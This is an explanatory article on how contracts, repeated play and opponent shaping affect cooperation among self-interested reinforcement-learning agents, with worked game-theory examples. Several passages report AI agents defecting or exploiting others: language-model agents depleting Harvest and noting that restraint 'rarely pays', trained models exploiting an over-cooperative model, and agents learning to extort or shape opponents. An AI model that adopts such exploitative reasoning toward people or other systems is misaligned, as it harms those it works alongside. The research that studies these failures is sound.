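# Formal contracts and commitment mechanisms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

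## Why do self-interested learning agents fail to cooperate, and what would a contract change?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, often with a separate reward for each. These agents can learn behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. One proposed remedy is a formal contract, a binding agreement that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. Economists have long studied such agreements, for example between an employer and an employee, and Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, gave them a general form for learning agents.

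### Rewards, policies and equilibria

The usual model is the Markov game, a game that runs over many steps. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all agents and ripe apples on a grid. All agents choose their actions simultaneously. The state and these actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. In many of the games researchers use, an agent sees only the part of the grid around it, so its policy depends on that partial view instead of the full state.

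Training pushes an agent's policy towards a high value of

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected sum of the agent's own rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The other agents' rewards appear nowhere in the formula. That is all "self-interested" means for a learning agent, and it is enough to cause the trouble: an action that brings the agent 1 and costs its neighbours 10 registers in its training as a gain of 1.

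Welfare is the sum of all agents' values. A set of policies is Pareto-optimal if no other set makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Neither concept predicts what self-interested agents will do, so game theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Learning may not end at an equilibrium, but any other set of policies is fragile because at least one agent could earn more by changing its policy.

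### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest example has two agents, one step and two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D). In each cell below, the first number is the reward for the agent choosing the row, and the second is the reward for the agent choosing the column.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent earns −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning the best reply to anything the other agent might do. The game is symmetric, so both agents defect, and (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium. Welfare there is −4, the lowest in the table, while mutual cooperation would give −2.

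Defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's reward by 2, whatever the other agent does. The table also shows why Pareto optimality is a weak goal. The outcome in which one agent exploits the other, with rewards 0 and −3, is Pareto-optimal because any change would hurt the exploiter, yet it has lower welfare than mutual cooperation.

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent's self-interested choice leads to lower welfare than cooperation would. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call a dilemma strict if an agent's cooperation always raises welfare, defection always gives the individual a higher payoff, and everybody prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all three conditions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition that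 suits long games with many players. Agents must prefer universal cooperation both to universal defection and to being a cooperator among defectors, and they must have at least one of two motives to defect. These are fear, when others defect and would exploit a cooperator, and greed, when others cooperate and a defector can profit from it. In the table, fear is the motive for choosing −2 over −3, and greed is the motive for choosing 0 over −1.

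### Adding a promise to pay

Suppose the two agents agree before they play that whoever defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. Christoffersen and colleagues use this contract as their first illustration, and it changes the rewards as follows.

| What the agents do | Rewards in the original game (row agent, column agent) | Payment under the contract | Rewards after payment (row agent, column agent) |
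|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | none | −1 and −1 |
| Only the column agent defects | −3 and 0 | column agent pays 1.5 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Only the row agent defects | 0 and −3 | row agent pays 1.5 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 and −2 | 1.5 each way | −2 and −2 |

Cooperating now earns −1 rather than the −1.5 from defecting if the other agent cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if the other agent defects. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, and (C, C) is the only Nash equilibrium.

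Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice, so 1.5 is only one option. Let the payment be t. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0 − t, so cooperation is better when t > 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns −3 + t and defecting earns −2, so the condition is again t > 1. At exactly 1 the agents are indifferent. This threshold equals what a defector gains (1) and is less than what the victim loses (2), so a contract can stop the harm without compensating the victim in full.

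The contract transfers reward between the agents without creating any. In every row of the table, the two agents' rewards have the same sum before and after payment, because one agent receives what the other pays. Once both agents cooperate, neither pays anything, because the contract only fines misbehaviour. A contract that pays an agent for useful work keeps transferring reward even when both agents cooperate.

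Self-interested agents have reason to sign the contract, even though neither cares about the other's reward. Participation is voluntary, and if either agent refuses, they play the original game, in which each can expect −2. If both accept, each can expect −1. Accepting therefore gains an agent 1 if the other accepts and changes nothing if the other refuses.

The argument works backwards, from how the agents would play after each vote to the vote itself. It assumes that they will play sensibly whichever way the vote goes, which Nash equilibrium does not guarantee. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example from Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning itself earns nothing. One agent could offer to pay another for cleaning. Suppose the would-be cleaner's policy is never to clean, whatever the offer. Then the other agent gains nothing by making an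 offer, and if it makes none, the would-be cleaner loses nothing by refusing to clean. Neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. But the refusal is an empty threat, because with a good enough contract in force, the would-be cleaner would earn more by cleaning.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that the policies remain an equilibrium from every state, including states the agents never reach. Christoffersen and colleagues use this concept to prove that contracts lead to the highest possible welfare, given a rich enough set of contracts and a single agent that proposes them. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) also use it in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for contracts that an outside party offers. Whether trained agents behave this way is an empirical question. A learning agent that has rarely experienced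 a contract may respond badly to it, in which case the backward argument no longer holds.

### Three test environments

A one-step payoff table leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard to learn. In longer games, the agent has to discover a pattern of movement that amounts to cooperating, rather than choose a single "cooperate" action. The damage from selfish behaviour may also come hundreds of steps after the reward for it. Three grid games recur in the research on contracts.

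In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field fed by a separate river, where waste builds up. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Agents can remove waste, but they earn no reward for it. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, and every episode starts at that saturation point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody has cleaned. Once somebody is cleaning, any other agent does better by staying among the apples.

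Agents in Cleanup can cooperate by dividing the labour. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with an extra penalty for being ahead of the others, and in the successful groups, two agents did most of the cleaning. A contract has to make cleaning worthwhile for the agents who do it.

In **Harvest**, apples again earn 1 each, but agents can destroy the supply by picking, because an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In the 2018 rules, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within a distance of two cells, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore takes about 20 steps on average to refill with three or more apples nearby, and about 200 with only one. Each agent gains from picking fast, even though the group does better when enough apples are left to regrow. The original Harvest and Cleanup also gave agents a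 beam for fining one another, which took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Christoffersen and colleagues removed the beam from Harvest, so their agents could not punish one another this way.

In the Coin Game, two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a small grid. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) still uses the standard rules, under which an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Ivanov and colleagues dropped the penalty. In their version, played on a 7 × 7 grid over 50 steps, an agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Taking the other agent's coin still wastes value, because the taker earns only 0.2 for a coin that could have earned its owner 1.

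The dilemma is milder in the 1-and-0.2 version of the Coin Game than under the standard rules. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates that under the standard rules, if the agents collect one coin at every step, each averages 0.5 per step when both keep to their own colour and 0 when both take every coin they can. The same calculation for the 1-and-0.2 version gives 0.5 and 0.3, so mutual defection destroys less than half of the reward. An agent that defects alone in this version averages about 0.55, from all of its own coins and half of the other agent's at 0.2 each, so there is only a small temptation to defect. A contract that succeeds here has therefore passed an easier test than one that succeeds under the standard rules.

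Self-interested learners can do much worse than learners trained on a common reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a collection of fast reimplementations of such games, trained the same algorithm with each agent's own reward and with a single reward common to all. The mean return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common one in their version of Cleanup, 67 and 420 in an open-field version of Harvest, and 39 and 164 in the standard Coin Game. In Cleanup, agents that kept part of their own reward and shared the rest did better still, reaching 1,780. A likely reason the common reward did worse than this is that it makes it hard for an agent to find out which of its own actions helped. A contract that matches "fully cooperative" training may therefore still fall well short of the best possible outcome.

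The same SocialJax experiments suggest that agents defect for different reasons in the two games. In Cleanup the motive was greed, because an agent gets more reward by stopping once enough others clean. In the open-field Harvest it was fear. An agent did better by showing restraint if all the others did, but one defector could ruin the others' returns by taking the last apple in a patch. On this evidence, a contract for Cleanup has to compensate the agents that clean, while much of the value of a contract for Harvest would lie in assuring each agent that the others will hold back.

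Agents built on large language models know a great deal about cooperation but can still fail to cooperate. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules the agents had to work out for themselves. Five copies of one model played five trials of up to 400 steps and carried written notes from one trial to the next. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over the trials, for nearly every model. In Harvest, every team stripped the orchard before the trial was over. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest, peaking in the second trial and declining afterwards, and their notes show why: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

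In a team of five different models, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river while others nearly stopped, which benefited the team but not Claude. In Harvest, the same model stopped holding back, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did with the weaker models. The evidence is thin, with three random configurations per model in each game, and the agents could not communicate, let alone make an agreement. But it suggests that agents don't fail to cooperate for lack of understanding, since the Claude agents in Harvest understood the dilemma rather well and concluded that holding back was a mistake.

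### Payments, actions and programs

Researchers use the word "commitment" whether an agent binds itself to a payment, an action, or a whole strategy.

Under the 1.5 rule, both agents remain free to defect and commit in advance only to the payment a defector must make. In Cleanup, the corresponding contract pays an agent a fixed amount for each piece of waste it removes. This contract requires only a way to count the waste, not a description of how to clean the river, because the learning algorithm finds the behaviour that earns the payment.

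An action commitment removes an agent's freedom to act otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that alone promised to cooperate would get −3, because the other would defect, but a joint promise works and gives each agent −1. Christoffersen and colleagues object that agents will only sign action commitments that leave all of them better off in the original rewards, and conclude that no agent would ever bind itself to clean in Cleanup. As stated, this seems too strong, because two agents could bind themselves to take turns and both come out ahead. The agents would have to write out the turn-taking, though, and Willis and colleagues count this burden against contracts over joint actions, which require agents to specify what they would agree to for every joint action in every state.

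In a program game, each agent commits to an entire strategy by submitting a computer program that plays on its behalf. The programs can inspect or simulate one another before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn −1 each. An agent that submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither agent gains by switching. This requires no transfer of reward, but each program must be able to inspect or simulate the other, and the program an agent shows must be the one that runs.

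Commitments to payments depend on enforcement, which the basic model assumes. Formally, a contract θ assigns to each state and joint action a list of transfers, one per agent, that sum to zero. The game adds these transfers to the ordinary rewards, so the agents train on R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + θ(s, a). An agent that defects under the 1.5 rule cannot break the contract, because the simulator automatically subtracts 1.5 from its reward and adds 1.5 to the other agent's. Outside a simulator, some person or institution has to notice the defection and make the defector pay.

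## How far can repeated play align incentives without an enforcer?

If two agents expect to meet again, each can punish a defection by refusing to cooperate later, without a third party to notice the defection or collect a fine. In game theory, this threat is nearly always enough to sustain cooperation when agents are patient and can see what the others do. Cooperation is harder to achieve when agents misread one another or have to learn to cooperate by trial and error.

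### The grim trigger and the folk theorem

Suppose the two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over with no known last round. Game theorists usually write the discount factor as δ instead of γ. Both agents follow a strategy called the grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Permanent cooperation is worth −1 − δ − δ² − … = −1/(1 − δ) to each of them. An agent that defects gets 0 now and −2 in every later round. Cooperation holds if

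−1/(1 − δ) ≥ 0 − 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains the agent 1 today and costs it 1 in every round afterwards, so an agent that gives the future enough weight won't do it. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth −10 and defecting −18.

The threat is credible because once each agent expects the other to defect forever, its best reply is to defect too. A pair of grim triggers is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One can also read δ as the probability that another round will follow, so with a δ of 1/2 the agents expect to play two rounds in total. But the threat fails if they know which round is the last. Both defect in that round whatever happened before, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, the threat can't deter defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

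Threats of this kind can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved for subgame-perfect equilibria in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, any feasible and individually rational average payoffs can arise in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets more than it could secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. In the running example, a player can secure −2. With three or more players, the theorem also requires "full dimensionality", which means that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the others can punish one player and still reward those who carry out the punishment.

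In some of these equilibria, one agent exploits the other. Suppose the row agent cooperates in every round, the column agent defects in four rounds out of ten, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The row agent averages −1.8 and the column agent −0.6. Both do better than the −2 they would get under permanent defection, so neither gains by departing if they are patient enough. Permanent defection from the first round is also an equilibrium, at any δ. The folk theorem therefore shows that agents can cooperate without an enforcer, but gives no reason to expect them to do so.

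### When agents misread one another

The grim trigger is expensive if agents make mistakes about what happened. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that in each round of mutual cooperation there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, which sets off permanent defection. The value V of cooperating then satisfies

V = −1 + 0.9 × [0.95V + 0.05 × (−20)],

where −20 is the value of permanent defection. The solution is about −13.1, compared with −10 when there are no mistakes, so false alarms destroy almost a third of what the agents gain from cooperating. Cooperation breaks down after 20 rounds on average, and it never returns.

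Forgiving agents do better. If an alarm leads to only two rounds of mutual defection before both cooperate again, cooperating is worth about −10.8. Assuming that a real defection always raises the alarm, defecting would be worth −11.3, so the shorter punishment still deters it. A single round of punishment is too lenient, since cooperating would be worth −10.4 and defecting −10.2. The mildest punishment that deters defection is best for the agents, because false alarms trigger it even when both are cooperating.

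Even the mild version hurts both agents after a false alarm. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out when agents can avoid this waste. In their model, agents can't see each other's actions, only a public outcome that depends on those actions and on chance. They prove that any feasible, individually rational payoffs can still arise in equilibrium if agents discount the future little enough and the outcomes are informative in the right way. The central requirement is that, for some joint actions, no deviation by one agent produces the same outcome probabilities as a deviation by another.

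If that holds, the evidence points towards a particular agent. The others can then punish this suspect by shifting future reward from it to themselves, which loses much less reward overall than if everybody stops cooperating. In Cleanup, if the agents see only the total amount of waste in the river and clean equally well, a dirtier river looks the same whoever stopped cleaning. They can tell who stopped if each agent has its own stretch of river. The result concerns the limit of very patient agents, so it doesn't guarantee a small loss at a δ of 0.9.

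### Promises of payment that nobody enforces

Agents can also promise each other payments that no one enforces. Economists call this a relational contract. Each party keeps its promise only because it gains more from continuing the relationship than from cheating.

In a simplified version of Cleanup, one agent can clean the river each round, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The other agent promises to pay the cleaner 2 afterwards. Once the river is clean, the payer would do better that round by keeping the 2. But if it does, the cleaner never cleans again, and the payer loses 3 − 2 = 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the payer therefore keeps its promise if 2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

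Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, gives the general condition for such promises to enforce themselves:

δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄) ≥ W_max − W_min.

Here s is the two parties' expected combined payoff per period while the relationship lasts, and s̄ is what their combined payoff would be after it ended. W_max and W_min are the largest and smallest discretionary payments the contract promises. The difference between these payments measures how tempting cheating can be, and it cannot exceed the discounted value of continuing the relationship.

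In the example, the relationship produces a surplus of 3 − 1 = 2 per round and the promised payment is either 2 or 0, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. This is lower than the 2/3 above because Levin's condition counts both parties' stakes. The cleaner could pay a fixed fee of 1 at the start of each round, which would leave the whole surplus with the party tempted to cheat. More patience allows a bigger gap and so stronger incentives. The cap also affects the form of the contract. When the paying party cannot see the worker's effort, Levin finds that the best self-enforcing contract has just two levels of pay, intuitively because it is best to use all of a limited gap.

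### How an enforceable contract can undermine a promise

Levin's condition depends as much on s̄, the parties' fallback after a broken promise, as on the relationship itself. Raising s̄ makes promises harder to keep, and an enforceable contract can raise it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple case. Suppose a court becomes available that enforces the 1.5 fine for defecting, at a running cost of 0.2 per round to each agent. If the agents fell out, they would now use the court and earn −1.2 per round each, where they would previously have defected and earned −2. The grim-trigger condition becomes

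−1/(1 − δ) ≥ 0 − 1.2δ/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 5/6. Agents with a δ of 0.8 could cooperate for −1 each before the court opened. Afterwards the threat is too weak to hold them, so they rely on the court and get −1.2.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show that a good enough enforceable contract can make all unenforced promises infeasible, including those that would have produced the best possible outcome. In their model, a firm and a worker can both see whether the worker has contributed something of value. A court can verify only a second measure, which is right on average but sometimes rewards the wrong effort. The firm can promise a bonus for the real contribution, sign an enforceable contract on the imperfect measure, or combine the two.

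A numerical example using the formulas of Baker and colleagues shows the effect. A contribution is worth 1 to the firm. The worker chooses the probability a of making one, at a cost of 3a², and could earn 0.02 elsewhere. The interest rate is 5 per cent per period, and the variance of the measure's distortion is 0.4.

| | Promise only | Enforceable contract also available |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit per period if it keeps a promise to pay a bonus of 1 | 0.0633 | 0.0633 |
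| Profit per period after breaking the promise | 0 | 0.0395 |
| Present value of what it loses by breaking the promise | 1.27 | 0.48 |
| Does it pay the bonus of 1? | yes | no |

No smaller bonus works either, because the firm would save more by breaking its promise than it would lose. It ends up with only the enforceable contract and a profit of 0.0395. The worker nets 0.02 in both cases, so the pair's combined payoff falls by the amount the firm loses.

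The effect reverses if the enforceable contract is too poor to be worth signing by itself. The firm's fallback is then to shut down and earn nothing, with or without the contract. But the contract can still make the ongoing relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose by breaking its promise. With an interest rate of 8 per cent and a distortion variance of 4, adding the contract raises the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise from 0.69 to 0.73.

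Crowding out therefore requires an enforceable contract that works tolerably well without trust, and parties who would still sign it after one of them had broken a promise. The second condition may not hold. Baker and colleagues themselves note that a breach may also spoil later enforceable contracts, because these often rest on unwritten understandings. Among people, one kind of enforcement also rarely replaces the other entirely. Almost all contracts rely on both, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021).

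### Why independent learners end up defecting

All of this describes agents that already play an equilibrium. Learning agents must first reach one, and there are very many they could reach.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the running example. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 1/2 that cooperation requires. Independent learners, each using gradient ascent on its own expected reward, still averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

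*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) explains why agents that respond only to the other's last move can learn to cooperate less. Let r be the other agent's reciprocity, defined as how much more likely it is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. In the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. An agent that cooperates slightly more often therefore loses 1 for each extra cooperation and gains 2r through the other agent's response. This is worthwhile only if r is above 1/2. Two agents with random initial policies show no reciprocity on average, so each learns to cooperate less, which gives the other even less reason to start reciprocating.

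The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, called LOLA, changes what an agent optimises. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), its value given the other agent's current parameters θ². A LOLA learner tries to increase

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇V²(θ¹, θ²).

A LOLA agent maximizes its value after the other agent has taken one learning step Δθ², of size η, in the direction that improves the other agent's value V². That step depends on the LOLA agent's own parameters θ¹. If the LOLA agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the other agent's next learning step will be towards cooperation, and LOLA includes this effect in the gradient. Researchers call such methods opponent shaping.

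Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0 per cent for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for independent learners. The second figure can't mean that a fifth of the independent runs ended in cooperation, because independent learners would then have averaged about −1.8. An agent facing an independent learner also gets a higher reward if it switches from independent learning to LOLA. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent got −1.28 against an independent learner, which got −1.54, whereas two independent learners got −1.99 each.

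These results depended on strong assumptions. LOLA needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to the parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. Indiscriminate collecting would give 50 per cent. LOLA also treats the other agent as an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without being shaped in return.

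### Reciprocity in recent learning agents

The problem also affects language models, even though they start out with cooperative habits from earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that standard reinforcement learning removes these habits. They trained several open models on their own payoffs in three two-player games. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make it harder to recognise, and the other two involved dividing items. In all three, average rewards converged to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily.

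LOLA is impractical for models of this size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Advantage Alignment adds a term to the learning update that multiplies the agent's own recent advantages by the other agent's current advantage. This comes close to building reciprocity into the learning rule, because it makes the agent more likely to help the other agent when things have gone well for it lately, and more likely to hurt the other agent when they have gone badly.

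The resulting agents reached higher joint payoffs and punished greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues froze one of them and let an ordinary learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it. Training requires the other agents' advantages, and therefore access to their rewards, though the finished agents don't need this access. Competing companies would have to share reward information or train against stand-ins for each other's agents, and an agreement to do so would itself need some kind of enforcement.

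Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special learning rule. Their agents played half of their 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed policies. They weren't told which kind they were facing, so they had to work it out during play and adapt. The agents learned to cooperate with each other both with a standard algorithm and with a new one that plans ahead using a learned model of the game.

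An agent that adapts within an episode can be extorted, because an opponent can arrange its responses so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms. Weis and colleagues trained a second agent against a frozen adaptive one, and the second agent learned to extort the first. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative. The agents collapsed into mutual defection when they knew who their opponent was, or when they trained only against each other.

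Two fully rational agents would defect throughout a game of exactly 100 rounds, so this cooperation depends on the agents not learning to exploit the end. Weis and colleagues treat the fixed length as an approximation of an endless game, which they consider adequate for their small networks. Larger models might well learn to exploit the fixed length.

Wolfe and Plotkin found another route to cooperation in simulated populations of 2,500 agents that all learn from playing one another. If every agent learned at the same rate, the whole population ended in unconditional defection. If learning rates varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, at the cost-to-benefit ratio used in the simulations, forgives about half of all defections. Agents in both populations quickly stopped forgiving, but in the mixed population the slow learners were still reciprocating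 strongly at that point, which made cooperation worthwhile for the others. Forgiveness then recovered until no agent could gain by cooperating more or less. These agents have only two parameters each and compute their gradients exactly, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to large neural networks.

An agent can also exploit another by shaping how it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent learned to influence how an ordinary learner developed over a series of repeated games, and scored higher in all of them. In one game it averaged 2.98 per step while its opponent averaged 1.01. The folk theorem allows lopsided outcomes like this one.

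## When do binding payments lead to the best joint outcome?

Threats of future punishment can sustain cooperation between patient agents, but they can also sustain exploitation or permanent defection. Binding contracts can rule out these worse outcomes. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent proposes a contract, the others accept or reject it, and the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. The result holds even in a game with a single step, so the agents don't need to be patient. However, the proposer keeps all the gains from cooperation.

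### Adding contracts to a game

A contract consists of a transfer function θ, which sets zero-sum payments for each state and joint action, and a signing payment, which is a one-off transfer between the agents when they accept the contract. The contract space Θ is the set of all contracts the rules allow.

Christoffersen and colleagues build a larger Markov game around the original one. It has three stages:

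1. One agent, the proposer, chooses a contract from Θ. It may choose the null contract, which transfers nothing.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. If all of them accept, they make the signing payment and play the original game with rewards R + θ. If anyone rejects, they play it with the original rewards R.

Every agent has a veto, since the proposer can offer the null contract and the others can reject any offer. Once the agents sign a contract, it binds them until the game ends.

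A sufficiently flexible transfer function could replace the signing payment. In an endless game, a transfer of (1 − γ)P at every step, whatever the agents do, is worth as much as a payment of P at the start. But keeping the two separate makes the proof easier to follow, because the transfer function controls behaviour and the signing payment divides the gains.

### Why a selfish proposer maximises welfare

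Let W* be the highest welfare the agents could reach together. Let dᵢ be agent i's fallback, the value it expects if any agent rejects the contract and they all play the original game.

The proof starts with a limit on what the proposer can get. Transfers sum to zero at every step and all agents discount at the same rate, so payments don't change the sum of the agents' values, which can never exceed W*. Each responder i gets at least dᵢ, because it could reject. The proposer can therefore get no more than

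W* − Σdᵢ,

where the sum runs over the responders.

A forcing contract lets the proposer get as close to this limit as it likes. The contract specifies a joint policy that achieves W*, and any agent that departs from it pays a fine to the other agents. If the fine is large enough, every agent follows the policy. Let vᵢ be what responder i earns by following it. The proposer asks each responder for a signing payment of vᵢ − dᵢ − ε, for a small ε > 0. If this amount is negative, the proposer pays the responder instead. Each responder ends up with dᵢ + ε, slightly more than its fallback, so it accepts. In a game with n agents, the proposer gets W* − Σdᵢ − (n − 1)ε.

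If the proposer got less than the limit of W* − Σdᵢ, it could do better by switching to the forcing contract and choosing ε so that (n − 1)ε is smaller than the shortfall. So in every equilibrium the proposer gets exactly W* − Σdᵢ. The responders get at least Σdᵢ in total, so welfare is at least W*. Since W* is also the maximum, welfare is exactly W*.

The proposer maximises total reward because it keeps whatever is left after the others receive what they would get by rejecting the contract. It cannot give them less than that, so it can increase its own reward only by increasing the total.

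### Could the agents reject everything?

With a single responder, the proof rules out an equilibrium in which the responder accepts no contract and welfare stays below W*. A plan to reject every offer is not subgame perfect, because the responder gains by accepting a contract that gives it ε more than its fallback.

When several responders vote simultaneously, subgame perfection alone doesn't guarantee that they accept a contract that would benefit all of them. If each expects another to reject, its own vote changes nothing, so rejecting is a best reply. One remedy is to let them vote in turn. If everyone before the last voter has accepted, the last voter gains ε by accepting too. The voter before it predicts this and accepts for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Alternatively, one can assume that no agent casts a vote that could hurt it and could never help it, which rules out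 rejecting a contract worth dᵢ + ε.

The proof also treats the fallbacks as fixed. This is reasonable in a Markov game, where policies depend only on the current state and every rejection leads to the same state. The assumption may fail if agents can remember what they rejected. Suppose the best total for two agents is 4, and the original game has two equilibria, one giving the proposer 3 and the responder 0, and the other the reverse. The agents might play the first if the proposer makes no offer, and the second if the responder rejects an offer. The responder would then accept only an offer that gives it at least 3, leaving the proposer at most 1. The proposer would rather make no offer and take its 3, so welfare stays at 3.

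### Who gets the gains

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the row agent proposes the contract. Without a contract, both agents defect, so the column agent's fallback is −2. Mutual cooperation gives the highest welfare, which is also −2. The row agent can therefore get at most −2 − (−2) = 0.

The row agent proposes the 1.5 fine for defection and a signing payment of 1 from the column agent. Both then cooperate and earn −1 each, and the signing payment changes their payoffs to 0 for the row agent and −2 for the column agent. The table compares other possible demands.

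| Signing payment the row agent demands | Column agent's reward if it accepts | Column agent's response | Final rewards (row agent, column agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | accepts | −1 and −1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | accepts | −0.5 and −1.5 |
| 1 | −2 | accepts, though indifferent | 0 and −2 |
| 1.2 | −2.2 | rejects | −2 and −2 |

At a payment of exactly 1, the column agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If it rejected, the row agent would do better to ask for 0.99, and better still to ask for 0.999, so no offer would be the best one. The column agent therefore accepts in the only equilibrium. In training, however, an indifferent agent gets no signal toward either choice, so the proposer may need to leave it a small margin.

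The row agent could also propose a contract that lets it defect while the column agent cooperates. The payoffs would then total −3, and the column agent would still need −2 to accept. That would leave the row agent with only −1, so it does better with a contract for mutual cooperation.

Cooperation raises welfare by 2, from −4 to −2, and the row agent receives the entire gain. It ends up with 0, as much as it would get by defecting against a cooperator. The column agent does no better or worse than it would without contracts, and the theorem does not guarantee it any benefit, however large the total gain.

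Who proposes the contract can matter more than who does the work in deciding how the gain is split. In the simplified Cleanup game, cleaning the river costs the cleaner 1 and brings the other agent 3. The river gets cleaned whichever agent proposes, but the proposer keeps the net gain of 2. If the other agent proposes, it pays the cleaner 1 to cover the cost, and if the cleaner proposes, it charges 3.

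Choosing the proposer at random would make this fairer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's expected payoff would then be (0 − 2)/2 = −1. Both would still cooperate whichever one proposed, but after each draw one of them would get only −2.

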